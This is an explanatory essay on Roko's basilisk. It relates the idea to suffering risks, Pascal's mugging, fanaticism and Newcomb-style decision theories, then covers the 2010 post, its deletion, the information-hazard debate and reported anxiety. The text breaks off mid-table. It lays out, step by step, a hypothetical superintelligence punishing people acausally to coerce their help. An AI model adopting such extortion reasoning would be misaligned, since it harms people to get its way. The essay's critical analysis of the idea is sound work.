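# Acausal blackmail and Roko's basilisk as limiting cases of reasoning about suffering risks

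## What do "suffering risk", "Pascalian" and "acausal" mean?

Roko's basilisk is an argument about artificial intelligence that a user named Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and the risks of AI. In its common form, the argument is that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it. It would do this so that people today, foreseeing the punishment, would help. The punishment is so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh anything else a person could care about.

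*Acausal blackmail* is a threat that nobody delivers and that works, if at all, only because the target infers that another agent would punish refusal. In a *basilisk scenario*, a future or simulating superintelligence punishes people for not having served its ends, so as to influence what they do. Roko's basilisk is the best-known example. Such scenarios draw on three literatures that developed mostly separately: work in moral philosophy on astronomical suffering, the old puzzle about tiny chances of enormous stakes, and a dispute in decision theory over whether a choice can matter for things it does not cause.

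### Suffering risks

A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. DiGiovanni uses this definition, which comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor (2016), in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, and judges significance relative to the long-term future as a whole. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than the world contains now. He therefore denies that present-day animal farming is an s-risk that has come true, even though, on the figures DiGiovanni cites, the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020. Human extinction is a different kind of catastrophe because it leaves no people to suffer, whereas most s-risks require a future with a great many minds, which may also contain a great deal of happiness.

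Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An s-risk is *incidental* when the suffering is a by-product of something else that an agent wants. Factory farming works this way on a small scale. Nobody sets out to make the animals suffer, but keeping them in miserable conditions is the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat. A future economy might treat digital minds the same way in far greater numbers. An s-risk is *agential* when somebody intends the harm, as a sadistic dictator with advanced technology might. It is *natural* when no powerful agent is involved, as when wild animals suffer on a great many planets. (If human settlers carried the animals there, Baumann would count the result as incidental.) He worries less about natural s-risks because there is no evidence so far that such suffering is common in the universe. He describes all his examples as informed guesses that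 may miss most of what matters.

A basilisk scenario would be agential, though the superintelligence need not enjoy cruelty or hate anyone. It punishes because the prospect of punishment is useful to it. Baumann's typology allows for this, since he notes that one side in an escalating conflict might threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other yield. It is less clear that a basilisk scenario is large enough to count as a suffering risk. About eight billion people are alive today, fewer than the land animals that the meat industry kills in two months. Punishing every living person for the length of an ordinary life would be an unprecedented atrocity, but still well short of cosmic scale. To reach that scale, the storyteller has to add something, usually a punishment that lasts for an immense time or falls on an immense number of simulated copies, and can add as much as they like.

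Many people who put s-risks first hold a *suffering-focused view*, a moral view on which preventing suffering, especially intense suffering, takes priority over creating good things. DiGiovanni describes a weighted and a lexical version. On the weighted version, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also produces much more good. On the lexical version, of which negative utilitarianism is an example, an act that does not add to certain kinds of suffering on balance is always better than one that does, however much good the second act produces. A related view, the Asymmetry, holds only that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral.

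People can care about s-risks without holding any of these views, since nearly every moral view counts severe suffering as bad. But a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering evenly, may rank s-risks below extinction simply because she thinks they are improbable. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The priority someone gives s-risks therefore depends a lot on how they weigh probability against scale.

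### Expected value and Pascalian arguments

The usual answer is expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a coin game that costs a dollar to play and returns three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The player has a 1/2 chance of gaining two dollars and a 1/2 chance of losing one, so playing is worth (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents. Expected value theory says that the best act is the one with the greatest expected value.

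The same comparison can be made with suffering instead of dollars. A donor can either spare 10⁶ beings (a million) a life of misery for certain, or take a 10⁻¹⁵ chance (one in a million billion) of sparing 10²⁵ beings the same misery. The sure option spares 10⁶ beings. The gamble spares 10⁻¹⁵ × 10²⁵ = 10¹⁰ in expectation, ten thousand times as many. Expected value theory therefore recommends the gamble, although the donor who takes it will almost certainly help no one and leave a million beings in misery. The probability used in this calculation must be the *difference-making probability*, the chance that her own act changes whether the outcome occurs, rather than the chance that the outcome occurs at all, which may be much higher.

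This reasoning descends from an argument Blaise Pascal made in the seventeenth century. He argued that believing in God is the better bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his main argument with a table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

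Let p be the probability that God exists. Wagering for God is worth ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), where f₁ is the finite value of that wager if God does not exist. This sum is infinite for every p above zero, while wagering against God is worth some finite number. Wagering for God is therefore better whether p is 50 per cent or one in a trillion. The problem may seem to be the infinite value. Some philosophers doubt that infinite utility makes sense, or that a human being could appreciate more than a finite amount of it.

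The problem remains even when the payoffs are finite, as *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows in a short dialogue. The name comes from a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the mugger is much less likely to repay that much, so his credence falls as the offer rises.

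The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to deliver on any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 10¹⁸ extra happy days. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, which is more than the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

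Pascal is vulnerable because he commits to a single probability for every promise before the mugger names the reward. The mugger can then choose a reward large enough to outweigh that probability. If Pascal had said one in 10¹⁰⁰, the mugger would have offered more. Pascal's earlier answer would protect him only if his credence kept falling at least as fast as the promises grew, without limit, and it is hard to see why it should. A few symbols can express a number far larger than the count of atoms in the observable universe, so a claim about such a number is hardly more complicated than a claim about a thousand. The same argument applies to threats. If the mugger had threatened 10¹⁸ days of agony instead of offering a reward, the calculation would have been the same with the sign reversed.

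The general thesis behind the mugging is *fanaticism*, the view that a large enough stake outweighs any certain, finite good or bad, however improbable the stake is. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) states that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) adds a negative form, which fits threats. For any finite loss x and any non-zero probability p, there is some finite loss y such that bearing x for certain is better than running a risk p of y.

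Many people find this immediately absurd. They can avoid it by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, or by capping how much any outcome can count, but both responses have serious drawbacks. Suppose someone is about to create a world that is certain to contain a given number of happy lives, and she can trade it for a 99.9 per cent chance of vastly more. That looks like a good deal. She is then offered a long series of further trades on similar terms. If each trade is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, then the last option, a minute probability of an enormous number of lives, is better than the original one. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to turn down one of these trades, even though it would greatly increase the number of lives while barely lowering the probability.

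Wilkinson thinks fanaticism looks plausible compared with this and several worse consequences of rejecting it. One of the worse ones, he argues, is that opponents of fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Russell says he does not know whether fanaticism is true. He shows that the general principles behind two of the best arguments for it actually contradict it, though restricted versions of those principles support it again. So some arguments can fairly be called fanatical, but that does not yet refute them.

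"Pascalian" is used more loosely. Russell reserves it for wagers with infinite stakes. More broadly, a *Pascalian argument* is one whose recommendation depends on an enormous stake making up for a tiny and poorly supported probability. People who use the word as a criticism tend to combine several objections that are better considered separately.

A low probability is not a flaw in itself. A fair coin lands heads fifty times in a row with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, the same as in the donor's gamble, and anyone can check this by multiplication. Russell gives a more everyday example of a woman with a slight cough who stays away from her mother's birthday in case she has COVID-19 and might pass it to her grandfather. The cough is very likely nothing, but she may still be right to stay at home.

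A probability can be poorly supported as well as low. Bostrom's Pascal has no frequency or model behind his "one in 10 quadrillion". He chose it because it sounds suitably small, and 10⁻¹² or 10⁻³⁰ would have served as well. A probability can also be poorly supported without being low. For example, the chance that a new political movement will govern some country fifty years from now might not be low, but nobody could defend a precise figure for it. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* treats extremely low, imprecise and undefined probabilities as distinct problems for Pascal's wager.

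The mugging is maddening because lowering the probability never defeats it, since the mugger can raise the stake to match. The donor's gamble does not have this feature so long as its stake stays at 10²⁵ beings. If a sceptic convinces her that the chance is 10⁻²⁰, the gamble is worth only 10⁵ and the sure option wins. The break-even point is 10⁻¹⁹, and she can, at least in principle, use evidence to judge whether the chance is above or below it. But if the reply to the sceptic is that there might be 10³⁰ beings at stake, or 10⁴⁰ if 10³⁰ is not enough, then evidence about the probability no longer matters, and she faces the same problem as the mugger's victim.

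Basilisk scenarios are a limiting case of reasoning about s-risks in this sense. The starting point is an s-risk with a familiar mechanism, some rough evidence for its probability, and a limit on the possible suffering set by the available resources. Suppose the calculation remains probability times suffering, but the evidence gets weaker and the supposed suffering grows to compensate. The result is the basilisk once the scenario is merely conceivable and the suffering is as large as the story requires. The expected-value formula doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, if it did go wrong. The basilisk therefore deserves some attention even from people who find it silly, because anyone who defends work on s-risks by multiplication alone needs to explain why the same multiplication shouldn't lead them to accept the basilisk argument too.

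Vast goods raise the same difficulty as vast suffering. Classical *longtermism* makes improving the far future a moral priority, largely because the far future could hold so many good lives. Russell cites a 2003 estimate by Bostrom that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one part in 10²⁴ would do more good than saving a hundred thousand people directly. Someone who acted on that estimate would give up saving those people and almost certainly achieve nothing. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count fanaticism among the most pressing objections to their case. The summary's illustration is spending a billion dollars on making superintelligent AI safe, for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.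 That chance is far larger than 10⁻²⁴, and people fasten their seat belts against smaller risks on every trip, so the illustration seems a weak example of fanaticism unless the 1 in 100,000 is itself a guess.

### Acausal influence

The idea behind "acausal" comes from a puzzle about prediction. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks the reader to imagine having enormous confidence in a being's power to predict her choices. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99 per cent accuracy. The chooser faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box, and it has already made its prediction and left.

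Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates that taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But the million is already either in box B or absent, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case: $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is not. Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0 per cent took both boxes and 31.2 per cent took one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

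Under *causal decision theory*, the rational choice is the act with the best expected causal consequences. The chooser cannot change what is already in box B, so the probability that it is full is the same whichever act she chooses. Whatever that probability is, she expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes. *Evidential decision theory* instead favours the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. Learning that she had taken only box B would be strong evidence that it was full, so she takes only box B. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected value on the evidential calculation whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

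*Logical decision theory* is a family of theories, including timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose the functional version, compare the chooser and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will show 7336 for the same sum, although no signal has passed between them. The predictor has an accurate model of how the chooser reasons. If she supposes that her reasoning favours taking both boxes, she must also suppose that the model gave the same result and that box B is therefore empty, so she takes only box B.

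A second puzzle has no predictor. Two exact copies of one person sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players know they reason alike. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither copy can affect the other's choice and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other does. Copies who follow this advice each leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because one copy's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Logical decision theory also recommends cooperating, because the same reasoning takes place in both rooms and can only lead both copies to cooperate or both to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's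 *Causal Decision Theory* traces the split to the choice of probabilities. Probabilities conditional on the player's own act favour cooperating, while causal probabilities favour defecting. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure.

Evidential and logical decision theory agree on the cases so far but differ when an act is merely correlated with an outcome. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Standard evidential decision theory advises against smoking, because taking it up would be evidence of having the lesion. Functional decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it, because the lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anyone's reasoning and so doesn't depend on the outcome of that reasoning.

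| | Causal | Evidential (standard form) | Logical (functional version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take box B only | take box B only |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |

Defenders of causal decision theory answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They point out that a predictor could also pay people for following the rule "choose whatever comes first in the alphabet", and nobody would adopt the rule for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. This seems a good reply to the charge of unfairness, but it does not show that giving up $1,000 is rational once the predictor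 has gone, which is what concerns the causal theorist.

An influence is *acausal* when it runs through prediction or similarity between decision-makers, with no causal signal from one to the other. *Acausal trade* is an exchange of favours on that basis. For example, suppose two civilisations are too far apart to ever exchange signals. One cares about great art wherever it exists, the other about untouched wilderness, and each could easily provide some of what the other values. If each can predict the other's reasoning well enough, and provides its share if and only if it expects the other to do the same, both get more of what they value, much as the cooperating copies do. Baumann notes in a footnote that, on some decision theories, correlated decisions may let people affect regions of the universe that they cannot causally reach. The conditions for such trade are demanding. The copies reason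 alike by stipulation, but strangers would have to work out each other's existence, values and way of deciding without any contact, and each would need some assurance that the other had done so too.

An acausal trade becomes blackmail when one agent threatens a harm instead of offering a favour. The *threatener* is the agent that would punish refusal, and the *target* is the agent whose compliance it wants. They exchange no messages. The target complies because she works out that the threatener would punish her if she refused. In Roko's case, the threatener is a future AI and the target is a person living today. People today can causally affect a future AI, but the scenario also needs the AI's later decision to punish to influence the target's present decision to obey. That influence could only come through her own prediction of what the AI will do.

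## What did Roko argue in 2010, and what followed?

Roko's basilisk comes from a post about charitable giving. In July 2010 Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research charity that Yudkowsky had co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many of its supporters thought preventing human extinction mattered more than any other cause, and some donated so much of the money they shared with their partners that the partners threatened to leave. On 22 July Roko wrote about that strain in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. The next day he posted *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*, which contains the basilisk argument.

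Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so most people know it through later accounts. The two fullest are *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, and a reference page on the Alignment Forum. RationalWiki's editors have long criticised LessWrong, while the Alignment Forum is a sister site of LessWrong. Both accounts come from parties to the quarrel that followed, but they quote the same central passage and disagree mainly about how LessWrong's users reacted to it.

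### The AI that Roko was attacking

The institute hoped for what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a superintelligence that preserves what people value. Nobody can write those values down in full, and an AI that locked in its makers' values would lock in their mistakes too. For example, if a slaveholding society had built a superintelligence to enforce its morality, slavery might never have ended.

Yudkowsky's answer, in 2004, was *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would act where those wishes agree, rather than follow people's present wishes. For example, it would not give a patient a medicine that would poison her, even if she asked for it, because she would not ask if she knew. Nobody had an algorithm that could do this. Yudkowsky called the proposal "obsolete as of 2004", but people on LessWrong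 were still discussing it in 2010 as a plan for the AI, and Roko took it as his target. The AI in his post is therefore the kind the institute wanted, not a hostile or malfunctioning one.

### The argument step by step

Roko's central passage is about what might follow a "positive singularity", an explosion of machine intelligence that turns out well, if it leaves a single superintelligence (a "singleton") in control. His reasoning takes up a few dense sentences and has roughly these steps.

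1. Suppose that the effort to build a safe superintelligence succeeds, and that one AI acting on CEV comes to control the future.
2. By its own values, it would have been better for this AI to exist sooner, and for its creation to have been more likely. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could save many of them.
3. Money that people give now to reduce existential risk makes this outcome earlier or more likely.
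4. The AI can reason acausally. It can settle on a policy because of how people in the past would respond if they predicted that policy.
5. A policy of punishing people who knew about existential risk, but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing it, would lead some of them to give more.
6. The AI's values permit it to hurt a few people for the sake of a much larger number.
7. The AI may therefore have committed itself to punishing those donors.
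8. People who have already thought of this possibility are the likeliest targets, because a threat cannot move someone to whom it never occurred.

Roko seems to have liked the step from harm to permission least. He conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

The Alignment Forum account illustrates the acausal step with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that will run later. Bob will give Alice things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that he will one day exist, so she knows what he will do if she refuses, and it seems she has to pay.

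If Bob follows causal decision theory, the threat is empty, and Alice can see as much in his code. By the time Bob runs, her decision is over and hurting her would only waste resources. Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had proposed, does not dismiss the threat so quickly. If Alice models Bob accurately, she has in effect a copy of Bob in her head, and the two decisions hang together like those of the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Roko was trying to use Yudkowsky's decision theory against Yudkowsky's goal for AI. (Yudkowsky's reply, in short, was that no human being is in Alice's position and that Bob would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.)

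Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, wrote about "acausal blackmail" before Roko did, describing it in March 2010 as a consequence of timeless decision theory. According to *Roko's basilisk*, people at the institute were already discussing something like the basilisk by July. Roko added a particular threatener, the friendly AI, and a particular group of victims.

Roko suggested that the future may be "a world of fun and plenty" for people who now ignore existential risk, and a living hell for many of those trying to reduce it, perhaps the less generous half. Someone who gives away 30 per cent of her spare income would be in danger, while a neighbour who has never heard of the problem would be safe. Roko thought that if the donor gave more to avoid punishment, the AI would be even more likely to punish her, presumably because her fear shows that threats work on her. Anyone who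 accepts this argument has good reason to wish they had never heard of existential risk, and a reason not to mention it to friends.

Roko's post took its title from the way out he offered. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured and in which everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe. If a donor firmly resolves to give any lottery winnings to AI research and then buys a ticket, she wins and donates in some branch. Roko proposed that this would count as keeping her side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing it, he answered "sure". It is hard to see why the AI would agree. Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so on average across the branches the donor gives less than the price of a ticket. An AI prepared to punish people for giving only 90 per cent of their spare income would not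 obviously spare her.

### A warning that became a demand

Roko concluded that nobody should build this AI. In the comments he asked the institute to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who work against existential risk. This was a fairly natural criticism of the design, since a plan for a benevolent AI needs changing if it implies that the AI would torture its own supporters.

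Roko argued against building the AI, but most retellings reverse his conclusion and say that people had better help create it. According to the Alignment Forum account, RationalWiki's editors thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's AI programme, when he was criticising it. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, made the same correction in 2015 and traced the mistake to a confusion between asserting a conditional and arguing from it. Roko asserted that if people build an AI with these goals, it will punish donors. Someone who accepts that can either build the AI and pay up or refuse to build it, and Roko refused. Bensinger also noted that the people who describe the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it to raise funds.

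The popular version of Roko's argument adds an assumption that his post does not make, that somebody will build the AI whatever anyone does. RationalWiki's summary, for example, describes the superintelligence as hypothetical "but inevitable". If the AI is coming anyway, a fearful person can't escape it by refusing to build it, and can only choose whether to seek its favor. But the AI also has less reason to make the threat, since the threat can only make it arrive earlier and is no longer needed to bring it into existence.

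Roko's post concerned donors to existential-risk work, not suffering on a cosmic scale. Althaus and Gloor defined suffering risks (s-risks) six years later, and people brought the basilisk into the debate on s-risks after that. By then the idea had become looser. The threatener no longer had to be benevolent, and the punishment could last any length of time.

Some months after the deletion, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the argument. He said the harm he feared had to be multiplied by a small probability, but "not a very small one", more like 1 in 500. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal gives the mugger one chance in ten quadrillion of keeping his promise. Taking a 1-in-500 chance of prolonged torture seriously does not require fanaticism, and people reasonably change jobs or move house over lesser risks. But Roko gave nothing to support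 his figure. His version of the argument was poorly supported but not fully Pascalian. It became Pascalian when other people defended it by saying that the chance, however tiny, was not zero.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under the post, beginning "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capitals, he told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because such thinking was the only thing that could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through. He said people should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail. His comment ended with the remark that "you have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought".

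According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky removed the post and the whole discussion within four hours, and he banned the topic from the site. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false. Roko left LessWrong and deleted his other posts and comments.

One user tried to end the ban with a more ordinary threat. The user promised to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time a moderator censored a post, by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of provoking a harmful regulation. LessWrong's users took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

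A commenter on the original post compared the idea to *BLIT*, a 1988 short story by David Langford in which "basilisks" are images that destroy the mind of anyone who looks at them. People on LessWrong referred to "the Forbidden Post" for some months, and a user first called it Roko's basilisk in early 2011.

Accounts differ on how many readers believed Roko. RationalWiki describes commenters who complained that merely reading the post had made their punishment more likely. The Alignment Forum account says commenters broadly rejected the argument, on the ground that an AI which already exists has no reason to spend resources on punishing the past. Both descriptions could be true of the same thread, and RationalWiki also mentions that it contained extensive refutations. The ban made this hard for outsiders to check. They could see that the founder of a site devoted to rationality had shouted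 at Roko in capitals and erased all trace of what he had said, and many inferred that the site's users believed it.

An anonymous editor wrote as much on RationalWiki a few months later ("Yes they really do believe that"). The passage grew into an article, which was the main public source on the subject for several years. In July 2014, Slate published David Auerbach's *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*. Auerbach argued that people committed to timeless decision theory make the blackmail more likely by thinking about it, because they are the people it would work on. He did not claim that the basilisk was likely. He also wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the premises. The Alignment Forum account points out that neither he nor other critics offered evidence for this beyond the moderation itself.

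The webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk later in 2014, and LessWrong's users expected a wave of curious visitors. In the thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, several blamed Yudkowsky. One guessed that perhaps a hundred more people had heard of the idea because of his reaction. Another thought he had little reason to complain that people learned about it from RationalWiki, because he had kept LessWrong from discussing it for years.

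LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, after a little over five years, and published an explanation. By then the idea had spread beyond the site. The musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a video that year, and her relationship with Elon Musk reportedly began in 2018 over the same pun. Few LessWrong users still accept the argument. When a user posted *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* there in April 2026, other users voted it down to a score of minus eight.

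### Was there a case for deleting it?

Yudkowsky gave his reasons on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that it had been obvious to him that no AI acting on CEV would torture people for having heard of Roko's idea. But he had immediately generalised to similar scenarios, and he feared that somebody might find a version that worked. He was also indignant that Roko had promptly published an idea that Roko believed would get people tortured for thinking about it.

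This only partly fits his 2010 comment. He wrote there that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", which is a stronger claim than that some unknown variant might be dangerous. But in the same comment he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this would know enough to succeed. Outsiders were right that Yudkowsky was worried about something, but wrong to conclude that he accepted Roko's argument.

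An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from the spread of information. Instructions for making a dangerous virus, for example, are hazardous because of what a reader might do with them. A basilisk, in Langford's sense, is an information hazard that harms the person who takes in the information. Yudkowsky argued for deletion on the grounds that such ideas offer readers no benefit, so it hardly matters how plausible they are.

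The argument against sharing the post looks quite reasonable when written as algebra. Let q be the probability that reading the post exposes someone to a harm of size H, and let B be whatever good it does her. Showing it to her is worth B − qH. If B is zero, the result is negative for every q above zero, so nobody has to estimate q. The probability also drops out of Pascal's wager, but for a different reason. Pascal needed an infinite reward to outweigh the drawbacks of belief. Here there is no benefit to outweigh, so even a small H is enough.

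There were also reasons to keep the post up. Roko was criticising a plan that people at the institute took seriously, and if he was right, they needed to know. (He could have told them privately, without exposing anyone else.) The ban also had drawbacks. It removed the refutations from the site along with the argument, so a frightened reader could easily find out that the idea was forbidden but not what was wrong with it. If C measures the drawbacks of deletion, deleting is the better choice only when qH is greater than B + C, and then the size of q matters again. Someone who thinks that q is one in a trillion should leave the post up unless H is enormous, in which case the argument for deletion does become Pascalian.

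A simpler objection is that deleting the post very probably increased its readership by a large factor. This is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. If each reader bears an expected harm of qH, going from a few hundred readers to hundreds of thousands increases the total expected harm by Yudkowsky's own reasoning. He later agreed, at least about the result, and called the removal "a huge mistake". The Alignment Forum account quotes a paper on information hazards that had advised against this sort of reaction: "In many cases, the best response is no response."

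Still, one well-known failure is weak evidence about suppression in general, because nobody hears about the posts that moderators quietly remove and everyone forgets. Yudkowsky's reply in capital letters may have been a bigger mistake than his deletion of the post.

In his 2014 explanation, he described why he thought Roko's basilisk fails, but said he was doing so reluctantly and withholding other objections, because someone who learns what is wrong with a dangerous idea may learn how to fix it. This reasoning is familiar from the professional ethics of weapons experts, and a version of it returns in the debate over whether researchers should publish work on threats between AI systems. It is awkward when applied to the basilisk, because telling readers that further objections are too dangerous to state also tells them that an expert thinks the idea might be repairable.

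### How much harm did it do?

The evidence about people who were frightened is thin, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the dispute. According to Roko, one anonymous person at the Singularity Institute worried about the possibility so much that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky's deletion notice refers to "some readers" without giving a number. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers with nowhere else to turn had emailed them, but they don't give a number either. Gwern, a well-known LessWrong user, observed, however, that only a few people on the site seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

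The one attempt to count the people affected was a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. *Roko's basilisk* reports that 142 people (8.8 per cent) said yes, 189 (11.8 per cent) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4 per cent) said no. The respondents were self-selected, and "any sort of anxiety" covers anything from brief worry to a breakdown. The figures therefore show that more than one or two people felt the fear, but not whether it did anyone lasting damage. The respondents also knew the surrounding ideas unusually well, so we can infer little from them about the much larger public that read about the basilisk in a magazine.

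The most informative report is *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, which was online by May 2023. In it, a LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon says that about once a month a new user turns up worried about Roko's basilisk or something like it. The total number of readers is unknown. In his experience explanations do not help much, because the newcomer responds with an edge case that nobody has addressed and keeps worrying. He suspects that seeking reassurance feeds an anxiety loop, and recommends sleep, exercise, friends and, if the worry persists, a therapist or psychiatrist. He says that he knows around a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and are quite calm about it, but that he has never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried, so his advice is guesswork.

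One commenter on Roko's post had been worrying for about ten months, mainly about having already thought in too much detail about AIs or aliens that blackmail people. This fear is much closer to Yudkowsky's warning in capitals than to anything Roko proposed, and it does not involve donations. Such a warning is nearly impossible to follow, because checking whether one has thought too much about something means thinking about it. This is only one comment, but it suggests that the attempt to protect readers caused some of their fear.

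In 2025 the New York Times reported on Ziz LaSota, a blogger at the centre of a small group that became known as the Zizians, and described LaSota as preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted a blog post in which LaSota wrote about coming to believe that trying to save the world would lead to torture "until the end of the universe" by an alliance of every unfriendly AI. The post is evidence of one person's stated beliefs, but it does not show that the basilisk caused anything that LaSota or anyone else in the group did. LaSota's belief also reverses Roko's in some ways, because Roko imagined a friendly AI that punishes people for doing too little to save the world, while LaSota feared unfriendly ones that punish people for trying.

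### The basilisk as implicit religion

Many readers noticed that the basilisk resembles a divine judge, since it would punish those who heard the message and failed to act on it. RationalWiki's editors suggest mentally replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". Auerbach described the singularity, as Yudkowsky and many of the site's users understand it, as the arrival of "the machine equivalent of God". The anthropologist Beth Singler developed the comparison in a scholarly work, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), which treats thought experiments about the singularity as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form whether or not the people who hold them would call them religious.

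The likeness extends beyond the punishment to the risk of telling people about it. Roko's AI spares those who have never heard of it, so telling them puts them at risk, and Christian missionaries have had to answer the same objection about people who never heard the gospel. The comparison may also help explain the distress. RationalWiki's editors recommend therapists to frightened readers partly because therapists know about scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of having sinned that reassurance relieves only briefly. The newcomers Raemon describes, who return with another edge case after every explanation, sound rather similar.

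The idea of implicit religion fits what Roko wrote in 2010 less well. Unlike Pascal's gambler, who cannot affect whether God exists, Roko's donors could influence whether anyone would build the AI, or at least what goals it would have, and he wanted them to use that influence. The popular version, with its inevitable superintelligence and its demand for service, most resembles a religion. But even a close resemblance to religion does not settle whether the threat is real, which depends on whether an AI of the kind Roko described would have any reason to carry it out.

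## Would a future agent have any reason to carry out the punishment?

Most threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would harm the threatener. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, calls this a built-in implausibility, and thought the threatener had to make the threat plausible enough anyway. He was lecturing on diplomatic ultimatums, but a future AI that wants to influence people in the past has the same problem much more severely.

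### Extortion, trade and the baseline

Baumann works through a simple example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out everything Bob has, though doing so costs her $500. She demands $1,000 for leaving it alone. (In the earlier story about Bob's code, Alice was the target. Here she is the threatener.)

| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
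|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
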